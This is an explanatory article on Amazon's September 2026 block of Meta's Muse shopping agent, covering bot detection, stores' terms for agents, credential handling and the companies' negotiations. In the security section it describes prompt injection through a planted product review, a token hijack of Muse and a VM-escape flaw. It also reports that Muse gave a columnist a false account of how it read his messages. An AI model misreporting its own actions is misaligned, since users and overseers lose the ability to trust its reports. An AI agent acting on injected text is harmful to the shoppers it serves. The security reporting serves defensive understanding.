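# Amazon's block on Meta's Muse shopping agent (September 2026)

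## What is an AI shopping agent, and how does it reach a store?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, such as filling in forms or placing orders, rather than only answering questions. A shopping agent finds, chooses or buys goods for a person. Some stores run their own. A third-party agent is one run by a company other than the store. Meta and OpenAI were among the companies releasing such agents before the 2026 holidays, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

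Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched its personal AI agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. On 20 September, the online retailer Amazon began blocking Muse from shopping on Amazon.com for its users. Much of the argument that followed concerns how an agent accesses an online store and whether the store can detect it.

Stores already had to deal with a lot of automated traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that Cloudflare, an internet security company, attributed 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026 to bots, meaning automated programs of any sort. Thales, a French technology group, puts the share at 53% for 2026 and thinks bots overtook people in 2023. Both companies sell security services, and there is no standard measure because no single provider can observe the whole web. Websites were filtering out bots long before shopping agents existed, and the agents now encounter the same filters.

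### Crawlers, browsers and protocols

A crawler is a program that collects web pages in bulk, for search or for training AI, without acting for one customer. OpenAI's GPTBot, for instance, gathers text for training language models, and Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot builds an index for AI-powered search. Google distinguishes its crawlers from its "fetchers", which typically make a single request on behalf of a user. A chatbot that looks up a product page to answer a user's question about the product works roughly like a fetcher. It is a borderline case because it acts for one user but only reads the page and doesn't place an order.

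A shopping agent on the browser route operates the store's website through a web browser, as a person would. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop. The software sends a language model the current page's underlying code, a screenshot of the page, or both. The model picks the next action, such as clicking a button or typing in the search box. The software carries out that action, and the loop repeats with the changed page. Some agents use a browser on the provider's servers, and others use one on the user's own computer.

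Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, is of the second kind. Its built-in assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate Amazon.com, according to a US appeals court's description quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). The clicks therefore reach Amazon from the customer's computer, even though they are decided on Perplexity's servers.

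On the protocol route, the agent orders through a commerce protocol, an agreed technical format for exchanging product, order and payment data with the store, instead of using the store's web pages. Srinivasan (2026) noted in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* that PayPal, Google and Amazon had all launched protocols for agent purchases by January 2026. Shopify, whose software runs many brands' online shops, offers a variant in which it directs developers of buying agents to build its checkout technology into their tools.

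A store has much more control over agents that use a protocol than over those that use a browser. A protocol works only with the store's cooperation, so a store that wants no agents can decline to connect. An agent using a browser needs only a public website and, for most purchases, a customer's account. To refuse that agent, the store has to recognise it or rely on its maker or user to obey a rule.

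### One purchase through a browser

Take a user who asks an agent for a folding pushchair under $300.

To search a store, the agent needs the shopper's request, a browser and a site that loads. It opens the site, enters a query and sets the price filter. As with any anonymous visitor, the store can see the agent's network address, the text the browser sends to identify itself (the "user agent string"), the words of the query, and how the agent types and clicks.

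**Comparison.** To compare pushchairs, the agent has to read their product pages for price, folded size, delivery date and reviews. The store can record which pages it opens, in what order and how fast. A shopping agent most resembles a competitor's price-copying program at this stage, because both go through many listings and neither has bought anything yet. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), the contract terms its customers accept, exclude "any collection and use of any product listings, descriptions, or prices" from the permission to use the site. A strict reader could apply that wording to an agent's shortlist of pushchairs.

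**Login.** To order from a customer's account, the agent needs either credentials, such as a user name and password, or a browser in which the customer has already signed in. Once the agent is signed in, the store can link the visit to that customer and compare it with the customer's past visits. An agent running on a provider's servers may also access the account from a network address the customer has never used, as a thief with a stolen password might.

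**Basket.** The agent must pick the right model, colour, seller and quantity. The store can see what is in the basket and any changes to it. Ordinary agents can do this step. Wang and colleagues gave seven of them a mock shopping task that ran from search and filtering to the basket, along with a flight booking and a forum post. All seven completed every task, typically within three minutes.

**Confirmation.** A cautious agent shows the user the pushchair and the total and waits for a yes before buying, while a less cautious one goes ahead on the original instruction. The store usually cannot tell which happened, because the user and the agent communicate outside its website. Shopify's policy requires "buy-for-me" agents to include a step in which a human reviews the purchase, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025).

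**Payment.** If the account has a saved card, the agent only has to press the order button and may never handle the card number. Otherwise, it also needs the card details. The store can see the payment method, the delivery address and whether the charge succeeded, all of which may look the same as in the customer's earlier orders. An order that the agent completes, including payment, is an agentic order. If the agent only recommends the pushchair and the user buys it, the sale is an AI-referred sale. Figures for the two should not be mixed.

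Amazon's terms make the customer responsible for all activity under the account or its password. Under the contract, Amazon may therefore treat the agent's order as the customer's own.

### How a store can refuse

A website's mildest option is robots.txt, a public file that asks named automated programs to stay away. The standard for these files, *RFC 9309* (RFC Editor), sets out rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and that "are not a form of access authorization". In August 2025 Amazon added six AI-related crawlers to its file, including ones from Meta and Google, but the companies running them could choose whether to comply. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that such files do little against crawlers that ignore them, and that network-level blocking gives stronger protection but also has limits.

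Robots.txt is a poor fit for shopping agents because it was designed for crawlers. Google's ordinary crawlers always respect the file during automatic crawls, but its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore it because, Google says, a user requested the fetch. Google has put its own web-browsing agent, Google-Agent, in the second group, according to PPC Land's *Google-Agent joins the crawler list as AI browsing gets an official identity*. Google's reasoning has some force, since nobody expects a person's browser to check robots.txt before opening a page, but a store may see no reason to accept it from a company that makes agents.

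Amazon's Conditions of Use go further, with a section on agents that covers "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" on someone's behalf. An agent must give its name in every request, must not disguise itself as a human visitor, and must stay away once Amazon asks it to. Amazon also reserves the right to limit agents with technical measures, at its sole discretion. The section was already in the version of 30 May 2025 and remained when Amazon revised the terms on 14 August 2026, as PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026) confirmed.

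Amazon's terms cannot stop a program from loading a page, but they give Amazon grounds to act against the people involved, starting with the customer. The terms let Amazon refuse service, close accounts and cancel orders as it sees fit. These measures work whether or not Amazon can identify the software, but they penalize a customer who was trying to buy something.

The remaining method is bot detection, in which a site tries to recognise automated visitors and turn them away during the visit. The site can check whether the network address belongs to a data centre or a home connection, and some companies publish the addresses their bots use. It can also combine the browser's version, screen size, installed fonts and similar characteristics into a "fingerprint", and look at behaviour such as typing rhythm, scrolling and pointer movement. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) adds the timing of the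 traffic and traces in the lower layers of the network connection. According to PSE Consulting research cited in PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline*, Amazon uses fingerprinting together with a firewall product from its own cloud business.

Wang and colleagues tested how well a website can identify shopping agents. They built a dummy website, ran each of seven agents on it 1,000 times, and had 56 students do the same tasks. They trained a program to tell the visitors apart and scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed and false identifications lower the score. The program scored about 0.82 using browser characteristics alone, partly because several agents had identical fingerprints, and above 0.99 using behaviour alone. When it used both, its accuracy levelled off after about a minute, which would leave a store time to act before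 many purchases were complete.

A store should expect worse results than these laboratory figures, because the program only had to choose among seven known agents and a group of undergraduates. When the researchers tested it on a type of task it had not been trained on, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, although the score for the combined evidence stayed above 0.93. Commercial tools may do worse still. When Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, six of the seven agents still finished their tasks. The researchers think Cloudflare stopped the seventh, an earlier Meta agent called Manus, because it identifies itself. They did not test the paid products that a large retailer would be likely to use.

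When it is unclear whether a visitor is a person, a site can show a Captcha, a test meant to separate people from computers, such as picking out the photographs that contain a bus. AI models can now solve some of these tests, so passing one is weaker evidence that a visitor is human than it used to be. Amazon's terms forbid agents from completing them.

### Why detection also stops welcome agents

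Bot detection is designed to tell whether a visitor is a program. It reveals little about who sent the program or whether the store would want the order. For most of the web's history that hardly mattered, because a program filling a basket was probably malicious. Akamai, which sells bot detection and so has a commercial interest in the matter, argues that sorting bots into good and bad no longer works when agents act for users, and that sites need to establish a bot's identity and intent. In the pushchair purchase, the comparison stage resembled price scraping and the login could have resembled account theft, even though the agent was acting for a customer who was ready to pay.

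Some blocks are accidental. *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web* (Parvez, 2026) lists security measures and mistaken detection as a scraper alongside deliberate blocking. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, also describes agents triggering systems built to stop scrapers and fraud, and expects human customers to face more tests too. Accidental and deliberate blocks can look identical to users, since in both cases the page fails to load or the order does not go through. In October 2026, some users reported that their agents had stopped working on Cars.com and the rail company Amtrak's site, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). Without a statement from the companies, such reports are weak evidence of deliberate blocking.

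A store that wants to admit only some agents has to decide which ones and make exceptions for them. It also must be able to identify them, for example by a cryptographic signature on their requests, which requires the agents' makers to cooperate.

### Two permissions

The user who wants the pushchair can let the agent use their account and spend up to $300. That permission covers only what belongs to the customer, and the store claims the right to decide whether a program may operate its website. Amazon's dispute with the makers of agents is about whether an agent needs the store's permission as well as the customer's.

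American judges have disagreed about how much a user's permission counts when an agent enters a store. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court found that Amazon had not authorised Comet's access, whatever its users had allowed (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon*, 2026). In August an appeal court lifted the resulting order, holding that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon through Comet. A footnote in the ruling leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service for users (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Those terms let Amazon turn an agent away even if the customer has given the agent their password.

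## What happened between Amazon and Meta in September 2026?

Meta released Muse in the United States on Tuesday 8 September 2026, as a mobile app with a free version and two paid ones that allow heavier use. Users can name their agent and have it check email, manage a calendar, book a table or shop for them. Muse passed 730,000 downloads within five days, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* (Deutscher, 2026), and by Friday 18 September it had overtaken ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's App Store.

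Each user's Muse runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from Meta's other systems. A second agent, Sentinel, reviews sensitive actions such as purchases and keeps Muse from handling card numbers and account credentials directly. Meta designed these safeguards to protect users, and they don't address whether a store wants Muse to visit. Amazon says Meta never told it that Muse would be shopping on Amazon.com.

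### The request

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse and that Meta declined. If Amazon had no warning, the request presumably came after the launch, within a twelve-day window. Constantin mentions one request, but MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) refers to several, so Amazon may have asked more than once. This account comes mostly from Amazon because Meta did not answer reporters' questions about it.

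Amazon's rules for agents were already public when Muse appeared and included a duty to stay away when asked, so Meta had reason to expect the request. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, holds a copy that it dates to 5 May 2026. According to its *Provision record*, agents must also answer truthfully when a site tries to find out whether they are human, and must not bypass any measure meant to block or limit them. If Meta had responded to a block by disguising Muse better, that would have been a second breach.

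### The notice of 20 September

On the evening of Sunday 20 September, people who had sent Muse to shop on Amazon.com began to see a pop-up in which Amazon said that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated its Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, published Bishop's (2026) *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* at 11:05 that night. Bishop reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and that it had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse entirely. Amazon later confirmed to Bloomberg that it had started blocking Muse on Sunday evening. Some accounts date the block to Monday 21 September, when most of the press covered it. The time difference may explain some of the confusion, since Bishop's story appeared after two in the morning in New York.

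Amazon based the notice on its contract with the shopper and did not mention any law against unauthorized access to computers. This fits the appeal court's August ruling on Comet, which left Amazon able to regulate access through its customer terms. On Monday 21 September, Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of misleading the appeal court. Constantin noted that both the notice and the amended complaint relied on contract law rather than hacking law.

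### What the two companies said

Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson set out the company's position in an emailed statement to Bloomberg. She called it "fairly straightforward" that outside shopping apps should "operate openly" and accept a business's decision on whether to take part. She compared Muse to food delivery apps, which deal with restaurants, and online travel agencies, which deal with airlines. She said Muse had "the same obligations" and that Amazon had requested its removal for that reason.

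Her statement is mainly about consent. On this view, Amazon could block Muse even if the agent were perfectly safe, because a store gets to decide whether to take part.

Amazon also made more specific complaints to reporters. It told GeekWire that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Muse can also open a user's account pages and purchase history when the user asks, which in Amazon's view gives an undisclosed third party access to customer accounts. Amazon told Business Insider that Muse scrapes account data, and that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, so customers see products chosen without regard to their own history. Meta could in principle address these complaints by changing Muse, but the objection about consent could only be resolved by a deal or by Meta's withdrawal.

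Meta did not comment publicly on the block at first, and it did not respond to Bloomberg, Business Insider or GeekWire. The closest thing to a reply was in its launch announcement, written before the dispute became public, where Meta said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". According to Meta, login details that users share go into secure storage, and Muse can use them from there without seeing them. This addresses the complaint about credentials but doesn't explain why Meta kept Amazon in Muse after Amazon had asked it not to.

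Amazon blocked Muse before taking any legal action and declined to say whether it would sue Meta. It had taken Perplexity to court within months of Comet's launch.

### What the block covered

Amazon blocked only the agent, so Muse users could still shop on Amazon's website or app themselves. They could also use Alexa for Shopping, the agent that Amazon introduced in May 2026 and that works inside its own store. Muse could still shop at other stores, and its work with email and calendars did not depend on Amazon.

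After the block, users could no longer ask Muse to shop for them on Amazon, for example to buy a pushchair. Muse had also been able to search a user's past Amazon orders on request, so the block presumably also stopped it from finding and reordering items such as last year's printer cartridges.

Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself. If that's true, Amazon must have recognised it some other way. Muse may be easier to spot than Comet, which runs on the customer's own computer. If Muse browses from a virtual machine in Meta's systems, its traffic would reach Amazon from a data centre's network address, unless Meta routes it through somewhere else.

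### The markets on 21 September

Meta's shares rose by more than 11% on Monday 21 September, the first trading day after the block. Nusca (2026), in *An agentic skirmish*, the 22 September edition of Fortune's technology newsletter, also reported large gains for processor companies. Intel closed up 12% and Arm 17%. AMD gained 10%, which took its market value above $1 trillion for the first time. Nusca attributed the chip rally to optimism that Muse would increase semiconductor sales. Agents rely heavily on central processing units, the general-purpose chips that these companies make or design, to run their tools. To explain Meta's rise, Nusca pointed to its 3.6 billion daily users, a ready audience for a capable agent.

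Deutscher read the rally as a sign that investors did not expect Amazon's ban to hurt Muse's popularity. That is plausible, but a single day's prices are weak evidence. Investors were also reacting to Muse's climb to the top of the App Store, and that news could have outweighed any harm they expected from the block. Still, the rally makes it hard to argue that investors thought Muse needed Amazon to succeed.

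The newsletter's title fairly describes the events up to that point. Amazon had blocked one app, and Meta had not replied. Nusca attributed Amazon's rules on agents to competition, merchant consent and security. Hendrickson's statement was about consent, and the complaints to reporters were largely about security and privacy. Nusca added competition. He also noted that Amazon's own Buy for Me feature shops on other companies' websites whether or not the owners have agreed, although the owners can email Amazon to opt out.

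Within days of the block, Zuckerberg announced a group of retail partners for Muse that did not include Amazon. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Shopping Bot, So Zuckerberg Cut A Deal* (Tiarsmith, 2026) presented the announcement as a response to the block. The timing helped Meta, but large retailers rarely agree to partnerships in three or four days, so Meta had probably been talking to them before 20 September.

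### Two companies that already do business together

Amazon and Meta are also business partners. Since 2023, people have been able to buy Amazon products inside Facebook and Instagram. In April 2026, Meta agreed to use Graviton processors, the central processing units that Amazon designs for its cloud business.

The arrangement inside Facebook and Instagram is the closer parallel to Muse. It shows that Amazon will accept orders that begin in a Meta app if it has agreed to how they are placed. With Muse, Meta wrote the software and chose Amazon as one of the places where it would shop. Amazon says Meta did so without asking.

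The Graviton agreement gives Amazon another interest in agents. If agents need many central processing units, Amazon's cloud business may profit from their spread even while its store blocks Meta's. Both companies therefore have reasons to keep the dispute from escalating. That might help explain why Amazon had not sued Meta after the block, but neither company has given that as a reason.

### October: the block stays

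Muse kept growing after the block. Zuckerberg said that by late October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, and that shopping was its most common use. More than a quarter of Muse users had shopped with it, and their average purchase was above $200. These are Meta's own figures, and for most of the period they cover purchases from stores other than Amazon.

Zuckerberg said of retailers that had stayed out, "Obviously, not everyone wants to be an early adopter. That's fine." He offered to work with them on terms that made sense for them.

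In mid-October, more than three weeks after the Muse block, the press reported that Amazon was also blocking Grok Bot, the personal agent from Elon Musk's xAI.

On 29 October, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investment analysts on a call that few customers were buying through outside shopping agents because the experience was "still not great, nor more convenient than coming to a retailer directly" (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*). He did not name Muse. He also said that outside agents had not caused Amazon's weaker-than-expected advertising results that quarter.

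Jassy and Zuckerberg could both be right about the numbers. A quarter of 10 million people is 2.5 million, which is a lot for an app less than two months old but very few compared with Amazon's customer base. But Jassy's explanation leaves out that Amazon had been blocking Muse for more than five weeks by then, so few people could have bought anything on Amazon through Muse, however good the experience was.

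### November: negotiations

Jassy sounded more open on Tuesday 17 November, at a conference held by the news company Semafor. He said Amazon might still allow outside shopping agents. According to IT之家's *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验* (2026), a Chinese report published the next day, the agents would have to give users a good experience. Jassy also said they would have to provide a "fair exchange of value".

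In September, Hendrickson had defended a store's right to decide whether to take part. Jassy was now describing what might persuade Amazon to do so. These positions are consistent because a store that can refuse an agent can also set terms for admitting it. But Jassy's use of "value" suggests that Amazon wanted more from Meta than better security and an accurate label on Muse's requests.

Eight days later, on 25 November, Herrera (2026) reported in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* that the companies had held talks multiple times about connecting Muse to Amazon's store and ending the block. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and both companies declined to comment, so its details are less certain than what Jassy said on stage.

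According to those people, the two main points under negotiation are search results and advertising. Amazon's shoppers see paid placements as they look for a product, and an agent that chooses the product for them could bypass those placements. A deal would have to settle whether Muse considers the placements at all, and perhaps whether Meta compensates Amazon for the lost advertising in some other way. Amazon is also concerned about the quality of the results Muse would show, and its executives fear that agents will weaken the company's relationship with its customers.

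The companies also have to work out how Muse would connect to Amazon. Amazon would have more control if Muse used a commerce protocol than if it worked through a browser. Amazon's plans for its own shopping agent further complicate the talks, because any deal would give a competing agent access to Amazon.

Herrera described the discussions as fluid and said it was uncertain whether or when they would produce an agreement. Both chief executives would probably have to approve a deal. As of 25 November, two days before Black Friday, the block was still in force, so Muse's users had to do their Amazon shopping themselves. Amazon was not known to have sued Meta by then.

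## Were Amazon's objections to Muse well founded?

Amazon's description of how Muse works is largely right, but its case that Muse endangers customers is weaker. Meta's launch material confirms that its system stores shoppers' passwords, and an independent test found that Muse can see a customer's order history once it has the login. The claim that Muse doesn't identify itself is plausible, but the only evidence for it is Amazon's statement. None of Amazon's public complaints describes a customer who lost money or a password through Muse.

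The two companies also seem to mean different things by "Muse". When Meta says that Muse can't see passwords, it is referring to the AI agent inside its system. Amazon is complaining about the whole service, including Meta itself.

### How Muse handles a password

Each user's virtual machine runs in the cloud and has its own browser, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). It also holds the user's data and the credentials for any service the user connects. A store that Muse visits is therefore dealing with a browser in Meta's cloud, whatever device the customer uses.

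To let Muse into a store account, the user has to give Meta's system the password. The system puts it in secure storage, which Muse can use but can't read. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), published on launch day, gives Meta's technical account. The technology news site SiliconANGLE quotes Meta as saying that the "harness", the software that runs the AI model and carries out its actions, sits in an isolated cell and "doesn't see real credentials".

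Once a store accepts a password, it normally treats the browser as signed in and doesn't ask again for a while. The agent can then open pages and fill a basket without the password. Hiding the password protects it, but doesn't limit what the agent can do after login.

Sentinel, which runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but separately from it, is meant to limit what Muse can do. It must approve every Muse action before it reaches the internet. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks for an existing policy that authorises the action and prompts the user if there is none. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* adds that Sentinel distinguishes permission to read from permission to make changes, and that permissions expire. Low-risk tasks can go ahead without interrupting the user, but Muse is supposed to check with the user before it sends an email or buys something.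 Meta also gives users a log of everything Muse has done and plans to do.

Muse can pay through Link, a checkout service from the payments company Stripe. Link generates a card number that works only once, which keeps the user's real card details hidden.

### The charge that Meta gave no notice

Amazon says Meta never told it that Muse would shop in its store, and Meta has not publicly disputed this. Meta's launch post names Stripe, Shop Pay and the password manager 1Password, but not Amazon. The omission fits Amazon's account but doesn't prove it, since companies often talk privately before a launch, and only their correspondence could show whether Meta told Amazon.

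The charge that Meta gave no notice is probably the least important. Amazon's rules for agents don't appear to require developers to notify it in advance. The surprise also didn't last long, and Meta's later refusal of Amazon's removal requests, reported by MediaPost, gave Amazon a better complaint.

### The charge that Muse does not identify itself

Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself in the user agent string, as the Conditions of Use require. If so, Muse clearly breaches the terms, and Meta could fix this more easily than anything else Amazon objects to. Meta has not responded to this objection. Its launch post discusses passwords and permissions in some detail but does not mention how Muse identifies itself to websites.

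An outsider could check whether Muse identifies itself by sending it to a website they control and reading the server's log. Without such a test, the evidence comes from Amazon, which has the relevant logs but also an interest in the result. Meta evidently knows how to label an agent, since its earlier agent, Manus, identified itself in Wang and colleagues' tests.

Meta could argue, though it hasn't, that agents that identify themselves are easy to block, as apparently happened to Manus, so honest agents may lose out to anonymous ones. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements* lists Amazon's rule as unique among 352 platforms.

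This defence is weak, because anonymity has disadvantages for users as well as stores. If Muse's login looks like account theft, Amazon has good reason to challenge it or lock the account.

### The charge that Muse captures and stores credentials

Amazon worded this charge cautiously. The News International's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (2026), which relays GeekWire's reporting, gives it as Muse "seemingly capturing customer credentials". Some later coverage dropped "seemingly". TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports Amazon as saying outright that Muse captures credentials, and Fielding (2026), in *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, summarised Amazon's position as a claim that Muse is a safety risk. The qualifier matters because Amazon can't see into Meta's cloud. When a correct password arrives from an unfamiliar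 browser, Amazon can infer that someone has stored it, but can't see how.

Meta's launch post largely supports the inference. The credentials kept in secure storage include "passwords a person types into the browser themselves". Someone who signs in to Amazon through Muse's browser therefore leaves the password with Meta's system, even if they thought they were giving it only to Amazon. The word "capture" may make this sound more sinister than it is, since password managers also save what people type, usually after asking. Meta's post does not mention whether Muse asks first.

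The payments news site PYMNTS tried the other way of handing over a password in *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help*. It asked Muse to reorder six rolls of toilet paper on Amazon, and Muse needed the account's credentials, shared through a secure link, before it could see past orders. A customer who does that knows they are handing over a login. The test does not show whether the AI model could see the password. Someone would have to examine Meta's system to find out.

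Amazon's statements and Meta's assurances can both be true, although TechSpot thought they partly contradicted each other. Meta can store a password without giving its AI model access to it. Amazon then has to trust Meta to store the password securely, keep staff from accessing it and enter it only on Amazon's real login page. Amazon has no agreement with Meta that would let it check any of this. Banks object to shared credentials for similar reasons.

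For now, trusting Muse partly means trusting Meta's internal rules. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* cites a WIRED report in which Meta acknowledged that it can technically access the virtual machines, though company policy forbids it to access users' Muse data. Meta's record makes that policy harder to rely on. The consumer technology site Techlicious recounts that in 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Facebook had told people their information would stay private, then repeatedly allowed it to become public. The FTC fined the company $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement, and in 2023 accused it of further violations. None of this shows that Meta has misused a Muse password, but it is a fair reason to want stronger protection than a company policy.

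Meta said at launch that it would introduce a Confidential VM later in 2026, encrypted with a key that only the user holds, so that Meta could not read the contents. That would address much of the worry about access by Meta's staff. Amazon would still have to trust Meta's account of how the system worked, and encryption would not make Muse identify itself.

### The charge that Muse can reach account pages and order history

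Nobody seriously disputes this objection. To reorder toilet paper, Muse would almost certainly need to know which kind the customer bought last time, and the PYMNTS test indicates that it gets this information by signing in to the account. Meta's general answer is that users choose which services to connect and how much access to give, and can disconnect a service at any time.

Amazon calls Meta an undisclosed third party. Meta may be undisclosed to Amazon, but not to the customer who installed Muse and gave it the password. People are normally free to show their order history to anyone they like. But an Amazon password opens the whole account, which is much more than one task requires and may include relatives' addresses and years of purchases. With email, by contrast, users can let Muse read messages but not send them. Sentinel may restrict what Muse does in an Amazon account, but Meta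 sets up that restriction and Amazon can't see it.

It is harder to establish what Meta does with the information afterwards. Meta says it does not share conversations or data from the virtual machine with its advertising systems. It also says users can opt out of having their interactions train its AI models, which implies that training is the default. Meta does not define "interaction" in its launch post, so it is unclear whether the term covers an order history that Muse has read, which matters to Amazon's complaint.

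### What the design protects against, and what it doesn't

Keeping passwords from the model removes one serious danger, because a malicious web page can't trick the agent into revealing a password it doesn't have. Separate virtual machines should keep one user's agent away from another's data, and the approval step gives the user a chance to stop a bad purchase. Link's one-time card numbers help at unfamiliar shops. They may help less on Amazon if the account already has a saved card, because anyone controlling the signed-in browser could try to order with that card.

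The main danger that remains is prompt injection, in which someone plants text that an AI model mistakes for an instruction. A product review, for example, could contain a hidden command to buy a different item. Meta's guidance for developers, the "Agents Rule of Two", lists stolen private data and forced actions among the possible results. Under the rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent shopping on Amazon needs all three, since it reads listings written by strangers, uses a private account and places orders. By Meta's own standard, a person should supervise it. Muse's request for approval before a purchase provides some supervision if the user reads what they are approving.

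When The Verge's reviewer had Muse make a test purchase on Amazon, unrelated items were already in the basket. An agent in that situation has to leave out items the customer added earlier, and the customer needs to see the full contents before approving the order. According to AInauten's *Meta’s Muse AI works and creeps me out*, a summary of the review, shopping mostly worked, and the reservations were about data. One order is too few to tell how often Muse would make mistakes with a basket.

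The security researcher Patrick Wardle also found a way to take over the agent without the password. On 21 September, the day after Amazon's block began, he disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app. Columbus (2026) explains in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that malware already running on the user's Mac could change an undocumented setting so that the app sent its dictation traffic to an attacker. The attacker could then capture the authentication token, which authorizes control of the agent. Wardle used a hijacked Muse session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan on it.

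Meta removed the setting within a day. The attack also required malware on the Mac, and malware can do a lot of damage without Muse. But an attacker with the token could presumably have used Muse to get into connected store accounts too, subject to Sentinel's checks, without needing a password.

Muse's virtual machines also had a flaw that could have let a user break out and reach sensitive internal Meta databases, Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*. Meta fixed it before the public could use Muse, which is how security testing should work, but the flaw still shows that the isolation Meta advertises depends on software that can have serious mistakes. Even without knowing about either flaw, Amazon had reason to be wary of a newly launched service holding its customers' passwords.

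### Did Muse read messages without permission?

In late September, Jason Aten, a columnist at the business magazine Inc., wrote that Muse had read his private messages on his Mac without permission. TechRadar repeated this as fact in its headline, *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*. Meta denied the claim. The case bears on whether Muse's permission controls work, though it doesn't directly involve Amazon.

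*Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) traces the dispute through Aten's columns and Meta's replies. Meta's Andy Stone said Muse needs two permissions to read the Messages database: its own Messages Connector and Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that opens almost all of a user's files to an app. Aten said he had explicitly declined to connect Messages but later found it enabled in Muse's settings. In a follow-up column, he seemed to suggest he had turned Full Disk Access on and then off again, though Heer found his account of the sequence confusing.

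In *Muse privacy and trust*, the developer Reece (2026) describes adding test code to his own Mac app, which macOS refused to let read the database without Full Disk Access. He then tried going through another app that had the permission, but this triggered a warning that Aten would have noticed. Heer cites another developer, Jeff Johnson, who tried to reproduce the events and concluded that if Muse uploaded the database, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point.

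Their work makes it unlikely that Muse got past Apple's protection by itself. It doesn't explain why Aten found the Messages Connector, the permission Meta controlled, switched on after he had declined it. Muse also gave Aten a false explanation, that it had read his notifications. Anyone investigating a disputed order should therefore rely on Muse's log of its actions, not on the agent's own account.

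Apple announced in early October that it would require "very explicit user action" before an app could get Full Disk Access. Heer took this as a response to Aten's claim, but he also worried that dominant platforms could use privacy and security arguments to restrict competitors. People suspect Amazon of doing this because it has its own shopping agent and an advertising business to protect. That commercial motive is a reason to check Amazon's complaints, but most of them hold up reasonably well.

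*Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) described a Meta employee whose Muse reminded her, on her personal phone, to answer her sister's message on the encrypted service Signal. The reminder alone doesn't show that Muse bypassed a permission, because software with enough access to a device can read messages after Signal has decrypted them. But the sister presumably hadn't agreed to let Muse read her message, even if the employee had.

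## Which other AI companies has Amazon shut out?

Amazon had been trying to keep other companies' AI software out of its store for more than a year before it blocked Muse. By the summer of 2025 it had taken steps against Google, Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI. It soon added Meta, Huawei and Mistral, a French AI company, and in October 2026 users reported that it was blocking xAI's Grok Bot. Many of the programs were crawlers that weren't shopping for a customer, though news coverage tends to describe all of this as blocking AI agents.

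| Date | Software | Acting for a customer? | Amazon's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| By July 2025 | Google's Project Mariner | Yes, an agent | Entry in robots.txt |
| By July 2025 | Programs from Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI | Mostly no, crawlers | Entries in robots.txt |
| August 2025 | Six programs, from Meta, Google, Huawei, Mistral and others | No, crawlers | Entries in robots.txt |
| November 2025 | Perplexity's Comet | Yes, a browser with an agent | Warning letter, then a lawsuit |
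| November 2025 | OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot | No, a crawler | Entry in robots.txt |
| November 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT-User | Partly: it reads pages to answer one user's question | Entry in robots.txt |
| 20 September 2026 | Meta's Muse | Yes, an agent | Block, with a notice to the customer |
| 15 October 2026 (first reports) | xAI's Grok Bot | Yes, an agent | Block with a similar notice, according to users |

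### The first entries in robots.txt

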